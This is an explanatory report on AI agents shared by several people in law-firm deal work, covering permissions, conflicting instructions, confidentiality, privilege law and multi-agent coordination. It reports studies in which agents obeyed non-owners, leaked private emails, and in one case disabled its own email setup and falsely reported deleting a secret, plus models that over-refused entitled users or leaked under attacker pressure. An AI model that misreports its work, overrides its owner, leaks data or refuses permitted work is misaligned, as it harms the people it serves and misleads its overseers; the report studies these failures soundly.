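The more direct remedy is to check the permissions of the person asking. *Agent identity in Claude Tag* describes two features that Anthropic plans to add. With an "identity-aware overlay", Claude would act only if both the channel's settings and the requesting user's own permissions allowed it (U ∩ A). With temporary grants, a user could approve one sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. The overlay will still need a rule for threads in which several people give instructions. The safest rule is probably to require that all of them be allowed to take the action, but then a helpful comment from the trainee could stop a task that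 the partner had started.

### Leaving the check to the model

A firm could instead simply tell the agent who may see what. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works. In the study, 26 language models each guarded a resource, such as a salary database that a head of human resources may see but an engineer may not. Simulated users asked questions over as many as ten rounds. In some runs, unauthorised users falsely claimed to have permission or put pressure on the model. The models were scored out of 100 on keeping information from people without permission and, separately, on helping people who had it.

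GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping authorised users, so it protected the data partly by refusing people who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, at 84.1, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. A model that passes a single test question may therefore leak data later in the same conversation. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had disclosed something it shouldn't have in 36% of conversations by the last turn. GLM-5.3, a model with openly published weights, came closest to combining privacy and helpfulness, scoring 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for helpfulness.

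Other people's presence affected the models differently. In a follow-up with four models, Yang and colleagues removed everyone else from the conversation. All four then served authorised users better, GPT-5.2 by 39 points. But GPT-5.2 also leaked to an attacker in 32% of conversations when the two were alone, and never when legitimate users were present. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, protected privacy less well when other people were present. A firm that tests its agent with one user at a time can't assume the results will carry over to a channel with several users.

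The users were simulated and many were attackers, so these percentages don't predict how often a law firm's agent would leak. They are still a good reason to enforce permissions outside the model, as Agent Proxy does for the channel as a whole. A model can't reveal a file that its accounts can't open. Even with that protection, an agent can later tell the wrong person something it properly learned for another task. The next section covers this memory problem.

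### Preference, authority and interest

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but two people with the same permissions can still give it incompatible instructions. How the agent should respond depends on why they disagree.

Two associates might have conflicting preferences about how to sort the issues list, with one wanting it by cost and the other by deadline. Because they work for the same principal and either order would do, the agent can offer both views or pick one and tell them which it chose.

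In a conflict of authority, the agent receives two instructions it can't both follow, and one person has the right to decide. If an associate tells the agent to send a draft to the seller and the supervising partner tells it to wait, the agent should wait. It needs to know that the partner is in charge of the draft, but it doesn't need to find a compromise.

A conflict of interest arises when two people stand to gain from different outcomes and neither may decide for the other. For example, a buyer wants a low price and a seller wants a high one, and the seniority of their representatives does not settle the matter. An agent that takes instructions from both has no neutral way to choose a price. Giving each side a separate agent solves this problem, but those agents may then pursue incompatible tasks in the same deal room.

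Yang and colleagues express the general problem as a choice among possible actions. Each action a has a value vᵢ(a) for each person i, and each person has a weight wᵢ. The agent should choose the action with the largest total

w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

from those that the rules on authority and access allow. For a conflict of preference, almost any reasonable weights will do. Rules of authority remove some actions before the adding begins. In a conflict of interest, the weights themselves are what people disagree about. The study fixes the weights and rules in advance, so it tests whether models can follow a stated policy and leaves open what the policy should be.

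Current models also have a technical handicap here, because most training data puts everything a human writes under a single "user" label. The interfaces in the study worked the same way, so the researchers had to put several people's messages under that one label, with names attached, and the model had to work out from the text who had said what.

### How well models follow a known order of authority

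In the test of conflicting instructions, each simulated employee had an authority level from 1 to 10. A chief executive might tell the model to stop developing a product and to announce the decision, while an engineer asked it to continue and to post updates on a blog. The model had to choose which requests to accept and then carry them out within limits that a program could check, such as a maximum word count.

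The best models usually chose the right instructions to follow. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100 on this, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 96.9. The models were less accurate at carrying out instructions when users' instructions conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, fell from 86% to 62%.

Not all of that drop comes from the conflict. Yang and colleagues retested four models after removing the lower-ranked users, leaving only the top-ranked person's request. Qwen3-30B improved by 11 points and GPT-4o-mini by about 6, but GPT-5.2 hardly changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 7 points worse. For the last two, the instructions in the conflict cases may have been harder to carry out even without a rival request.

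An obvious remedy is to give the agent a verified list of everyone's role and authority, with a procedure for resolving conflicts. This raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by about 7 points, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 6, and had no clear effect on the other two models. A law firm that writes "the partner's instructions take priority" into a channel's standing instructions should test whether its agent follows them.

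The researchers also gave the highest authority to people with junior titles and told the models that authority depended on who owned the task. Three of the four models handled this well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 7 points, which suggests that it was partly relying on job title. That would be a problem in legal work, where a junior in-house lawyer may be authorised to instruct a senior partner. Yang and colleagues warn against treating seniority as a rule for real workplaces, and recommend basing authority on ownership, delegation and consent, and letting users contest the agent's decision.

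The third test, arranging a meeting, involved constraints more than commands. The best model, GLM-5.3, failed in a fifth of cases. Some models committed to a time before everyone had said when they were free. When a single organiser spoke for all the participants, with the same people and calendars, success rose by 15 to 32 points for all four models tested. This comparison is better evidence than the absolute success rates, which depended a good deal on which model played the users. It suggests that a deal team should sometimes choose one person to collect everyone's requests and pass them to the agent, even if the agent accepts messages from the whole team.

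### Agents that obey the wrong people

Everyone in those tests had a place in the organisation. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people with no authority over an agent give it orders. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, a shared chat server and control of their own computers. Each agent had an owner.

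The agents did most of what non-owners asked, unless it looked plainly harmful, even when the request did nothing for the owner. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and later the text of nine unrelated messages. Another non-owner told an agent a secret and then wanted it deleted. The agent disabled its own email set-up, which its owner had to rebuild, and reported success although the message was still in the mailbox.

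The agents also refused some requests. One declined to arrange a meeting with its owner for somebody it found suspicious, but it revealed the owner's private email address while refusing. In another case, one agent warned another that a person's requests looked like an attempt at manipulation, and both became more cautious.

Shapira and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", meaning a reliable representation of whom the agent serves, whom it is merely talking to, and what obligations it has to each. They found that agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. An owner can state in the agent's instructions that it belongs to her, but the model cannot reliably verify that a given message is from her.

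The study was exploratory and did not estimate how often such failures occur. Its agents had far more freedom than a careful firm would allow, and some had full administrator rights on their machines. Even so, a law firm can't solve the problem by telling its agent to obey only the firm. In a deal room that the firm hosts, the client is a guest and doesn't own the agent, yet the firm works for the client. The tax adviser is also a guest, and has good reason to ask for a contract but none to change the lawyers' draft. The agent has to distinguish between these guests, which it can't do if it only separates its owner from everyone else.

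### Harm to people who didn't ask

An agent can also follow the right person's instructions and still harm someone else. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies published up to September 2026 and found 118 distinct examples of risk when an assistant built around one user involves other people. In about a fifth of the roles it recorded, the other person wasn't using the assistant.

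Some harms affect the people who share the assistant. In families and other groups with a shared account, users left out sensitive details, deleted their histories or moved to private accounts because others could read what they typed. Private questions about a disagreement were later used in a confrontation. Junior lawyers might react similarly to an agent that the client can watch. A trainee who doesn't want the client to see a basic question may ask her own chatbot, which is outside the firm's controls.

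Other harms affect people who never see the conversation. An agent with access to someone's messages, calendar and documents can piece together sensitive facts about that person's friends and colleagues. An agent that gathers information can burden co-workers with requests. In one of the reviewed studies, an impersonator got an assistant to broadcast false claims about another person. In the invented acquisition, the smaller company's employees are in a similar position. Their contracts are in the deal room, and an agent that answers a question about staff costs could work out who is likely to lose a job. Nobody in the channel represents them, and checking U and A won't help, because the person who asks may be entitled to the files.

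Only 32 of the 118 examples came with a remedy that somebody had built or tested. For another 70, the studies only proposed one, and for the remaining 16 Chen and colleagues found none. These figures can't show how common the harms are, because Chen and colleagues included a study only if it identified a risk, which would have excluded studies of shared assistants that caused no trouble. About half of the 58 studies were also preprints. These limits are less likely to explain the shortage of tested remedies, since a researcher who had found one would have had good reason to publish it.

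### When an agent should speak without being asked

If people often fail to notice that they have given an agent incompatible instructions, it would help if the agent pointed this out, though an agent that speaks up too often will soon annoy people. Agents are starting to join conversations uninvited. When Claude Tag launched, Quartz reported that the product has an "ambient" mode, in which it can pass on relevant news or return to a stalled thread.

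In *ProACT*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system for making this decision. ProACT reads the conversation so far and looks for one of eight kinds of breakdown, including a conflict, a forgotten constraint, a discussion going in circles and a risky commitment. When it finds one, it should stay silent if people are already sorting the matter out. Otherwise it chooses a procedure suited to the problem, such as reminding the group of an earlier decision, and writes a short, neutral message.

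The researchers tested ProACT on 3,244 moments in group discussions, about three quarters of them from real meetings and software projects. They labeled exactly half as moments when an agent should have spoken. They compared ProACT with the same models simply writing the next message. Where silence was the preferred choice, the share of moments when the agent behaved appropriately rose from 65% to 90% with GPT-5.4. Four other models also improved on every measure.

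The comparison is somewhat unfair, because GPT-5.4 without ProACT replied every time and so could never get credit for silence. ProACT still spoke at 39% of the moments labeled for silence, although the judge found many of those messages acceptable. Real conversations probably need an agent's help much less than half the time. At the same rate, an agent would post about 37 unneeded comments in a thread of 100 messages where five called for one. The judge was another language model, and nobody in the recorded discussions could react to what the agent said. The researchers also point out that an agent that decides when to speak could steer a group, for instance by raising only some of the evidence or presenting the options unevenly.

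ProACT's criteria seem more useful than its scores. In the invented acquisition, the tax adviser recommends buying the company's assets while the law firm drafts a purchase of shares. An agent that could see both discussions should mention the mismatch once, briefly, to the people in charge of the deal's structure, unless they are already discussing the change.

### A partner and a general counsel disagree

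Suppose the partner at the law firm and the buyer's general counsel, who heads its legal department, share a channel with the firm's agent. The draft agreement says the buyer has to complete the purchase only if the largest customer agrees to stay. On Thursday the general counsel tells the agent to delete this condition, because the seller won't sign otherwise and the buyer wants to sign on Friday. The partner tells the agent to keep the condition.

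If the general counsel is a guest who can comment on the draft but not edit it, U and U ∩ A both block her request and allow the partner's. Under A, the agent may follow either of them, so the draft could reflect whichever message came last. Anthropic states that in a Claude Tag channel shared by two companies, Claude can use the channel's connections for the other company's people as well, so the general counsel could probably make the change through the agent. If the firm gives her full editing rights, all three rules allow both instructions, and none of them settles who decides what the deal should be.

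Professional rules are a better guide than seniority, since the two people are senior in different organisations. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the client decides the objectives of the work, and the lawyer has to consult the client about how to pursue them. Whether to risk losing the customer is a business decision, so the general counsel's instruction should normally prevail.

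Even so, the agent shouldn't delete the condition immediately. The partner may know of a risk that the general counsel doesn't, for example that the buyer's bank won't lend without the condition, and has a duty to explain it before she decides. She may also lack the authority to decide alone, if the buyer's board approved the purchase on the understanding that the customer would stay. An agent can't reliably tell either of these things from a job title.

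The disagreement could also become a conflict of interest. Suppose the general counsel asks the agent to remove the partner's warning about the customer from the issues list too. The firm has its own reason to keep a record of its advice, in case the customer leaves and the buyer blames its lawyers. The agent belongs to the firm but is working for the client, and it can't resolve the conflict by ranking one above the other. It should leave the warning in the list and let the two lawyers settle it directly.

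The agent can leave the shared draft unchanged, prepare a separate copy without the condition, and post one message setting out both instructions and asking the partner and the general counsel to choose. Meanwhile, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on their answer. The buyer may lose an hour, but if the agent deleted the condition and nobody noticed before Friday, the buyer could be bound to a purchase without its largest customer.

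The firm could write this procedure into the channel's standing instructions, though models vary in how well they follow such instructions. A firmer safeguard is to remove the right to edit the agreed draft from A. The agent could then write only to proposal copies, and a named person on each side would have to accept the changes. People would soon tire of approving corrected commas, so the firm might want to let the agent make minor edits by itself. But somebody would have to decide which edits are minor, and changing "must" to "may" in the customer condition could matter as much as deleting the condition.

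## Confidentiality and privilege in a shared workspace

An agent can follow the right person's instructions and later repeat what it learned to someone else. For a lawyer, such a leak can breach the duty of confidentiality, breach the information barrier between two clients, or waive privilege. These protections are distinct, but people often treat them as one, partly because a single misdirected email can break all three.

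### Three protections that fail separately

The duty of confidentiality is the broadest. Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's model rules forbids lawyers to reveal information about a client's matter without the client's consent, with some exceptions, and requires reasonable efforts to prevent accidental disclosure. Suppose a lawyer on the hypothetical acquisition has the agent book a hotel for the signing and lets it mention the purchase price in the email. The lawyer has breached the duty because the buyer never agreed to tell the hotel. This is true even though the hotel isn't another client and the price isn't privileged advice, since the seller already knows it.

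Information barriers come from the rules on conflicts of interest. Under Rule 1.7, a firm generally can't act for one client against another, or let its duties to one limit its work for another, unless the clients give informed consent. Rule 1.10 extends one lawyer's conflict to the whole firm, unless the lawyer came from another firm and the new firm screens her from the matter. Between current clients, a barrier usually isn't enough without consent, though clients may demand one before they consent.

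The buyer's law firm might hire a lawyer who used to represent the smaller company and screen her from the acquisition. If the agent then sends her its weekly summary, the buyer's information remains confidential and privileged because it hasn't left the firm. But the screen has failed, and the smaller company could ask a court to disqualify the firm.

Privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a client refuse to hand over confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice. The client can waive it. If the buyer's finance director puts the firm's advice in a folder that the seller can open, the buyer has probably waived privilege over that advice, even though the lawyers have breached no duty and the advice hasn't reached a team working for another client.

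### How an agent carries information across a barrier

Suppose the firm also advises the smaller company's largest customer, which is quietly planning to change suppliers next year. The buyer would offer less for the company if it knew about this plan. Both clients have agreed to let the firm act, provided that it uses separate teams with a barrier between them.

An ordinary search could carry the customer's plan across the barrier. A lawyer for the buyer asks the agent to collect everything about the supply agreement, and the results include a memo from the customer's matter. In *Agents and Ethical Walls*, Pereyra (2026), a co-founder of Harvey, warns that companies can share a name and that people misfile documents. The paper argues that the breach occurs as soon as the agent opens the memo, even if no lawyer sees the result. That may be stricter than the rules require, since nobody on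 the buyer's team has learned anything yet. But the firm would have trouble proving that the memo didn't affect the agent's answer.

Memory makes this harder to notice. While working for the customer, the agent might save a note that the supply agreement will probably end in the spring. When the buyer's team asks about the agreement months later, the system returns the note because it is relevant. *MAP-Graph* (2026) explains that a relevance score computed from a note's text can't show who may read the note or whether its source was private. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that current multi-agent frameworks either share all memory, which leaks information, or give each agent a closed store, which prevents useful learning.

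A summary can also repeat a fact without the access restrictions on its source. The head of the firm's manufacturing practice, who is allowed to see both matters, might ask for a list of risks across all clients. If the agent saves that list as a new document, people who can't open the original memo could read the customer's plan there. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) proposes that whatever an agent writes should inherit the authority label of the context that produced it. A law firm could apply the same rule to access restrictions, so that only people cleared for both matters could read a summary drawn from both.

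The agent could reveal the secret without stating it, for example by moving the supply agreement to the top of the issues list or suggesting that the price drop if the largest customer leaves. A filter that searches for the customer's words would not detect this.

*GateMem* (2026) tested shared assistants in simulated hospitals, offices, schools and households, and found that indirect questions caused many of the failures it examined in the medical cases. In one example, a patient's relative asked whether a file was the dermatology chart or the one about a sexually transmitted infection. One memory system marked its reply as redacted but still revealed which chart it was.

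In the office scenarios, GPT-5.4 with the full conversation history answered 89.6% of legitimate questions properly but failed 33.9% of the access tests. A retrieval system that accounted for who was asking and the access policy lowered those failures to 19.9%, but also lowered proper answers to 76%. In the medical scenarios, the same change reduced proper answers from 91.4% to 37.1%, while access failures stayed at about a tenth. Not every failure was a leak, because the benchmark also penalised agents for choosing the wrong type of response. The questions were designed to expose weaknesses, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary work.

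As with files, keeping forbidden notes out of the model's reach is safer. *AIM* (2026) does this in the search index, so no question, however worded, retrieves a note marked as another user's private information. This works only if the note is marked correctly. If the agent files the customer's plan under general market knowledge, the index will return it to anyone.

### Harvey's matter boundary

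Pereyra proposes making each matter a hard boundary. Every agent, document and conversation would belong to one matter, and an agent working on the acquisition could not open anything outside that matter. Harvey would take the barriers from systems that firms already use. These include Intapp, which checks for conflicts of interest at most of the 200 largest US firms, and iManage, which stores documents and controls access to them. If Intapp records a barrier between two matters, Harvey would enforce it whenever an agent retrieves documents, carries context between sessions or produces output.

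Harvey would also refuse access when it is uncertain. According to Pereyra, document systems often grant access in such cases and log it for later review. This can be tolerable for a junior lawyer who reads 30 to 50 documents a day and may notice that she has opened the wrong file. An agent can process hundreds in minutes, so Pereyra wants it to skip any document it can't confidently assign to the matter and flag the gap. In a due diligence table, each skipped contract would need its own row, or a reader might never know that nobody had checked it.

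These are a vendor's claims. Pereyra calls barriers the most important unsolved problem in legal AI, but ends by saying that Harvey enforces them "at every layer of agent operation". Most of his essay describes what a solution should look like, and he reports no tests.

Refusing uncertain documents only helps when the system detects the uncertainty. If someone files the customer's memo under the acquisition's matter number, Harvey will treat it as part of the acquisition. Pereyra also doesn't explain whose barriers apply when a client hosts the space and invites several law firms, as Dentsu does.

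Learned preferences are a harder problem. After months on the customer's matter, an agent might habitually list termination rights first, or treat this supplier's contracts as risky, because a partner kept correcting its drafts. Unlike a document, such a habit has no matter number or record in Intapp. If the agent keeps the habit when it moves to the acquisition, the buyer benefits from the customer's secret without anyone opening a restricted file. The firm could erase everything the agent has learned before it changes matters, but that would also remove harmless lessons, such as the partner's dislike of long sentences. To keep those, someone would have to separate lessons about the partner from lessons about the client.

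### An access rule for shared memory

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, set out a precise rule for what an agent may recall. Each saved note m carries a permanent record of when the system created it, which user and agents contributed, and which resources the agents read. When agent a serves user u at time t, it may use the note only if

Agents(m) ⊆ Agents(u, t) and Resources(m) ⊆ Resources(a, t)

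The user must currently be allowed to call every agent that helped write the note, and the agent answering must be allowed to open everything the note drew on.

If the firm runs a separate agent for each matter, the rule works well. The buyer's lawyers can't call the customer's agent, and their own agent can't open the customer's folder, so the note about the spring fails both conditions. The rule uses current permissions, so a barrier that goes up in June also hides notes from March. That would help a firm that has to screen a newly hired lawyer.

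Like Claude Tag's rule for channels, this one doesn't require users to have their own rights to the resources, so the trainee could still learn about the buyer's financial model from the agent's notes. If one agent serves both matters and can open both folders, everyone who can call it meets both conditions, and the barrier no longer keeps the matters separate.

A remark that someone types into the chat may draw on no resources. The second condition then always holds, because the empty set is a subset of every set, so only the list of agents protects the remark. Rezazadeh and colleagues also provide "write policies" that can keep a note private to one user or remove names before others can read it. Removing the customer's name wouldn't hide much here, because the buyer knows who the largest customer is.

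An agent could also write a new note from older notes alone, without opening any folder. Its list of resources could then be empty unless the new note inherits the older notes' sources. MAP-Graph's records include references to parent notes for this purpose.

Rezazadeh and colleagues describe three settings for Collaborative Memory: everyone shares everything, users have different rights, or rights change over time. They claim the framework provably follows the permissions, but any such proof assumes that the system has recorded every source. AIM credits them with identifying the need for tests with several users. GateMem is now such a test, but its comparison doesn't include Collaborative Memory.

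### Coordinating without revealing too much

Agents working on the same deal have to reveal some information to agree on dates and the order of work. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used calendars to measure how much agents reveal while coordinating. Five agents each managed a private calendar with 16 slots, many already full. They exchanged messages to arrange five meetings, one after another, each for three of the agents. An agent could move its user's errands to make room, but this carried a penalty that the other agents couldn't see.

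After each round, the researchers asked every agent how its beliefs about the other calendars had changed. They measured lost privacy in calendar slots, counting changes towards the truth and subtracting a fixed allowance for necessary communication. The table shows four of the seven models in games where the penalty for moving an errand varied.

| Model | Meetings arranged | Avoidable cost | Privacy lost (slots) |
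| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4% | 0.38 | 15.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.2% | 0.43 | 12.85 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 0.24 | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 76.8% | 1.49 | 4.60 |

The two models that arranged more meetings also revealed much more private information. But Llama 4 Maverick lost the least privacy of all seven models and had the lowest avoidable cost, so secrecy doesn't have to produce bad schedules. GPT-5.4 Mini seems to have kept the wrong things secret. It offered times about as often as the others, but only 6.3% of its messages mentioned its own costs or constraints, compared with 29.2% for the other models, so its partners had little idea whose errands to move.

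Zou and colleagues also tested simple programs that follow fixed rules. One program sent every cost to a single organiser, and it arranged all the meetings. The most secretive program had a measured privacy loss of zero and arranged only 49% of them when costs varied. A third replied only whether a proposed time was possible and managed 63%. (The privacy scores for programs and models use different methods, so only their success rates are comparable.)

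In a separate set of 504 games, some of which included an agent trying to extract information, agents told third parties about another agent's secret costs or errands. Gemini 3 Flash did so 678 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro 516 times. A law firm would have to protect both its own client's information and whatever the tax adviser's agent tells it in confidence.

In the main tests, no agent revealed the private reason for a calendar entry. The buyer's agent could probably also refuse a Friday signing without mentioning that the board is meeting about another purchase. It would be harder to stop the seller from noticing that the buyer refuses every Friday.

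### Who can be present without losing privilege

In the United States, privilege normally covers confidential communications between client and lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice. An outsider's presence can destroy the privilege, but courts make an exception for people whose help is needed for the advice. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, an essay by Roth and Wexler in the online edition of the Stanford Law Review, reviews these cases. In the leading case, *United States v. Kovel* (1961), which involved an accountant, the court asked whether the outsider was "necessary, or at least highly useful". Roth and Wexler stress that the client may choose the helper, for example by bringing an interpreter to a meeting.

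Some courts are stricter and require the outsider to be nearly indispensable. In *United States v. Ackert* (1999), the court that had decided *Kovel* refused to protect a tax lawyer's conversations with an investment banker about a proposed transaction, even though the banker had significantly helped the lawyer advise the client.

The tax adviser in the invented acquisition could fall on either side of this line. If the law firm can't give its advice until the adviser explains the buyer's accounts, the adviser resembles the accountant in Kovel. If the adviser independently recommends buying assets instead of shares, the lawyers' presence in the deal room doesn't make that recommendation privileged. The same thread could contain both the explanation and the recommendation.

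When separate clients, each with a lawyer, share a legal interest, common-interest protection may let them exchange privileged material without waiving privilege. Buyers and sellers can't assume it covers them. In *Ambac v. Countrywide* (2016), New York's highest court limited the protection to clients who face or reasonably expect litigation, and refused to apply it to documents that two companies had shared while preparing to merge. Some other American courts don't require litigation. If the buyer and the seller share an analysis of the supply agreement, it might therefore stay privileged in one state but not in another.

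Work-product protection covers material that a party or its representatives prepare for expected litigation. Sharing the material with an adviser generally doesn't end the protection, unless it makes an opponent likely to see the material. In civil cases an opponent can overcome the protection by showing a substantial need, but this rarely works for a lawyer's own opinions. Most work on an acquisition isn't done in expectation of a lawsuit, so an ordinary due diligence table probably wouldn't qualify.

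### United States v. Heppner

Bradley Heppner, a former executive charged with securities and wire fraud, used Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defence. His lawyers hadn't asked him to, but he later gave them the documents. Federal agents seized the documents and the logs of his prompts in a search. Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal court in Manhattan, ruled on 10 February 2026 that neither privilege nor work-product protection applied, and gave written reasons a week later, according to National Law Review's *The Intersection of AI and Attorney-Client Privilege*.

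Rakoff found that privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship" with a lawyer, and that Claude isn't one, according to Mondaq's *AI, Privilege, And The Future Of Confidentiality In The Workplace And Beyond*. He also found that Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality, because the provider's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' inputs and disclose them to third parties, including the government. He concluded that Heppner hadn't used Claude to obtain legal advice, though he thought the question was close. Heppner later sent the documents to his lawyers, but a document without privilege doesn't gain it when the client passes it on to a lawyer, as Hancock (2026) explains in *Your AI Conversations May Not Be Privileged*.

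Mondaq's *Federal Court Holds AI Communications Are Not Protected By Privilege* suggests that a court might treat a product such as Harvey differently, because its contracts restrict disclosure and forbid training on client data. This would answer Rakoff's point about confidentiality. But Roth and Wexler note that, in his view, the claim would fail simply because Claude is not a lawyer. On that reasoning, a client who consults an agent on their own would have no privilege, even if the contract protected confidentiality.

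Roth and Wexler think Rakoff asked the wrong question. Privilege can already cover a client's conversation with a non-lawyer, and they would apply the necessity test used for those conversations to chatbots. A client might use a chatbot to organise facts for a lawyer, or because an overworked public defender has no time for research. They reject the opposite view that a chatbot is just a tool like an online word processor, because people also consult it for expertise. They accept that Heppner might have lost under their test too.

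They also dispute that a provider's right to train on prompts necessarily destroys confidentiality. They argue that the client only has to take reasonable steps, and that the law doesn't require people to study the technical fine print of an online service. This argument is persuasive for a defendant without money or legal training, but less so for the buyer, which has a legal department and a law firm with time to read the fine print.

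Their objection on work product is stronger, because the federal rules for both civil and criminal cases expressly cover material made by the parties themselves. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi has nonetheless denied protection to documents made by clients, despite the wording of the civil rule. But in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a federal court in Michigan protected the chatbot conversation of a litigant who had no lawyer. A Colorado court took the same view in *Morgan v. V2X* (2026), although the other side had asked only for the name of the AI program.

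Commentators also disagree about whether legal advice stays privileged when a client pastes it into a chatbot. According to Mondaq's account of the ruling, Heppner waived privilege over any privileged information he typed in. Roth and Wexler read the decision as covering only his conversations with Claude, leaving what he had told his lawyers protected. The difference matters a great deal to a firm whose client copies its advice into a consumer product.

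### Prompts and logs in litigation

Prompts and logs can be evidence of what somebody knew and when. If the buyer later sues the seller for hiding the change-of-control clause, the seller could ask for the agent's records. An entry showing that the agent opened the supply agreement a week before signing would help the seller, and the buyer would struggle to claim privilege over that fact alone. The buyer would have a much stronger claim to privilege over the prompt on the next line, where its lawyer asks how the client could get out of the deal. Somebody would have to separate the two entries before handing over the log.

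Investigators may be able to get a firm's AI conversations from the provider without asking the firm. In *United States v. Kim*, a federal court in New York refused in June 2026 to block a warrant for a defendant's ChatGPT conversations, which the government sought directly from OpenAI. Roth and Wexler explain that privilege generally doesn't prevent such a seizure, though a court can still limit what investigators read afterwards.

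Pereyra wants a record of every document retrieved, so that a firm can prove to a court that its barrier held, but opponents may then ask for those records. The workspaces in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) keep settings, finished outputs and version history, but not conversations or records of tool use. This leaves fewer records for an opponent to demand or for the firm to show a judge. A firm has to decide what to keep before it expects a lawsuit, because after that it can't start deleting relevant records.

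Courts can also restrict AI tools. Smith (2026), in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*, describes an order that barred open-loop tools for all material exchanged in the case and required secure, closed systems instead. Smith writes for Everlaw, which sells software for handling such material. Under a similar order, a law firm with a compliant agent could still breach the order by sharing a folder with an adviser whose agent didn't comply.

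### What courts haven't decided

None of these cases involved a workspace shared by a client, its law firm and an outside adviser. Heppner used a consumer product alone, and the litigants in Warner and Morgan had no lawyers. No court appears to have decided whether the firm's agent in a shared workspace counts as ordinary software, like the online word processors that courts already accept, or as a kind of consultant whose help must be necessary. It is also unclear whether a thread stays confidential if the adviser could have opened it but never did, or how much of a summary is privileged when it mixes legal advice with the adviser's figures.

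Material in a workspace that the law firm runs should have a better chance of being privileged than Heppner's documents did, because the lawyers chose the tool for legal work and a contract protects what people type. The client's private questions to the agent probably have the weakest claim to privilege. If the general counsel asks the agent about the customer condition and no lawyer at the firm reads the answer, a judge who follows Rakoff may decide that the firm's ownership of the agent is not enough.

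Until courts settle these questions, the firm could keep legal advice in a thread that only the client and its lawyers can open. If the firm needs the tax adviser's help to give that advice, it could record the reason in writing and use a separate thread for that work. The agent would need separate memory for each thread, because otherwise it could carry information between the lawyers' thread and the adviser's.

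### English law

English law gives less protection to communications with advisers who are not lawyers. Goraya, Makhani and Nigam (2025), in *Digital strangers in litigation*, distinguish two kinds of privilege. Legal advice privilege protects confidential communications between lawyer and client, whether or not there is a dispute. Litigation privilege also covers communications with third parties, but only when their dominant purpose is litigation that has begun or is reasonably in prospect. Communications about a friendly acquisition rarely meet that test. In the *Prudential* case (2013), the UK Supreme Court refused to extend legal advice privilege to accountants who give advice on tax law.

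English courts are more forgiving when a client shares privileged advice in confidence. The client can often show it to an adviser for a limited purpose and still withhold it from everyone else. So in an English deal room, a tax adviser may do less harm by reading the lawyers' advice than by writing an analysis that isn't privileged.

Goraya and colleagues argue that uploading information to a public chatbot ends its confidentiality, while a private system under a strict contract could count as the firm's agent, much like an interpreter. All three work for a company that sells services to lawyers. They are writing about litigation, so their analogy may not apply to a deal.

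English law also sets a high standard for information barriers. In *Bolkiah v KPMG* (1999), a former client of KPMG, an accountancy firm, objected when the firm took on work against his interests. The House of Lords placed a heavy burden on KPMG to show that there was no real risk of his secrets reaching the new team, and found that its internal barrier was not enough. A law firm that moved an agent from the customer's matter to the acquisition would have to meet the same standard. The firm could produce records of every file the agent had opened, but would find it much harder to show that none of the agent's behaviour came from the customer's work.

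## Dividing one task among agents and editing the same document

Agents can interfere with each other even when they all work for one client and are allowed to read every file. Suppose the law firm in the invented acquisition uses several agents to review 2,000 contracts and draft a purchase agreement. The agents share a goal, so they have no conflicting instructions, but the firm still has to decide how to divide the work and what to do when one part depends on another.

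### Four ways to organise the agents

If one agent reads a distribution agreement with a change-of-control clause and another reads a later amendment that deletes the clause, neither can give the right answer from its own document alone.

Independent workers each take part of the task and don't exchange messages. If one worker reports a clause and another reports its deletion, the finished table would list these in separate rows, and the reader would have to connect them.

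In a lead-and-worker setup, the lead agent divides the task, gives the parts to workers and combines their results. If the lead can tell at the start that two documents belong together, it can give both to the same worker. If it finds this out only from the results, it can send a worker back to look again.

Peers message each other directly, with no lead. The agent with the amendment can warn another agent about it, but has to know which one to warn. Among n peers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten agents have 45 possible conversations, whereas a lead with ten workers has ten.

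Agents can also post partial results on a shared board. The agent with the amendment can then share its finding without knowing who needs it. This works only if the other agent reads the board before finishing its own work.

### When dividing the work helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent workers, a lead with workers, peers, and a hybrid in which workers had a lead but could also message each other. It didn't test a common board. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic attempted four sets of tasks, and eight of the models attempted two more, giving 260 combinations of model, structure and task set. The researchers kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same so that a team couldn't do better just by doing more work.

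The table shows the single agent's success rate on five of the task sets and each team's percentage change from that rate. For example, +80.8% on the financial tasks means that the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent workers | Lead and workers | Peers |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
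| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
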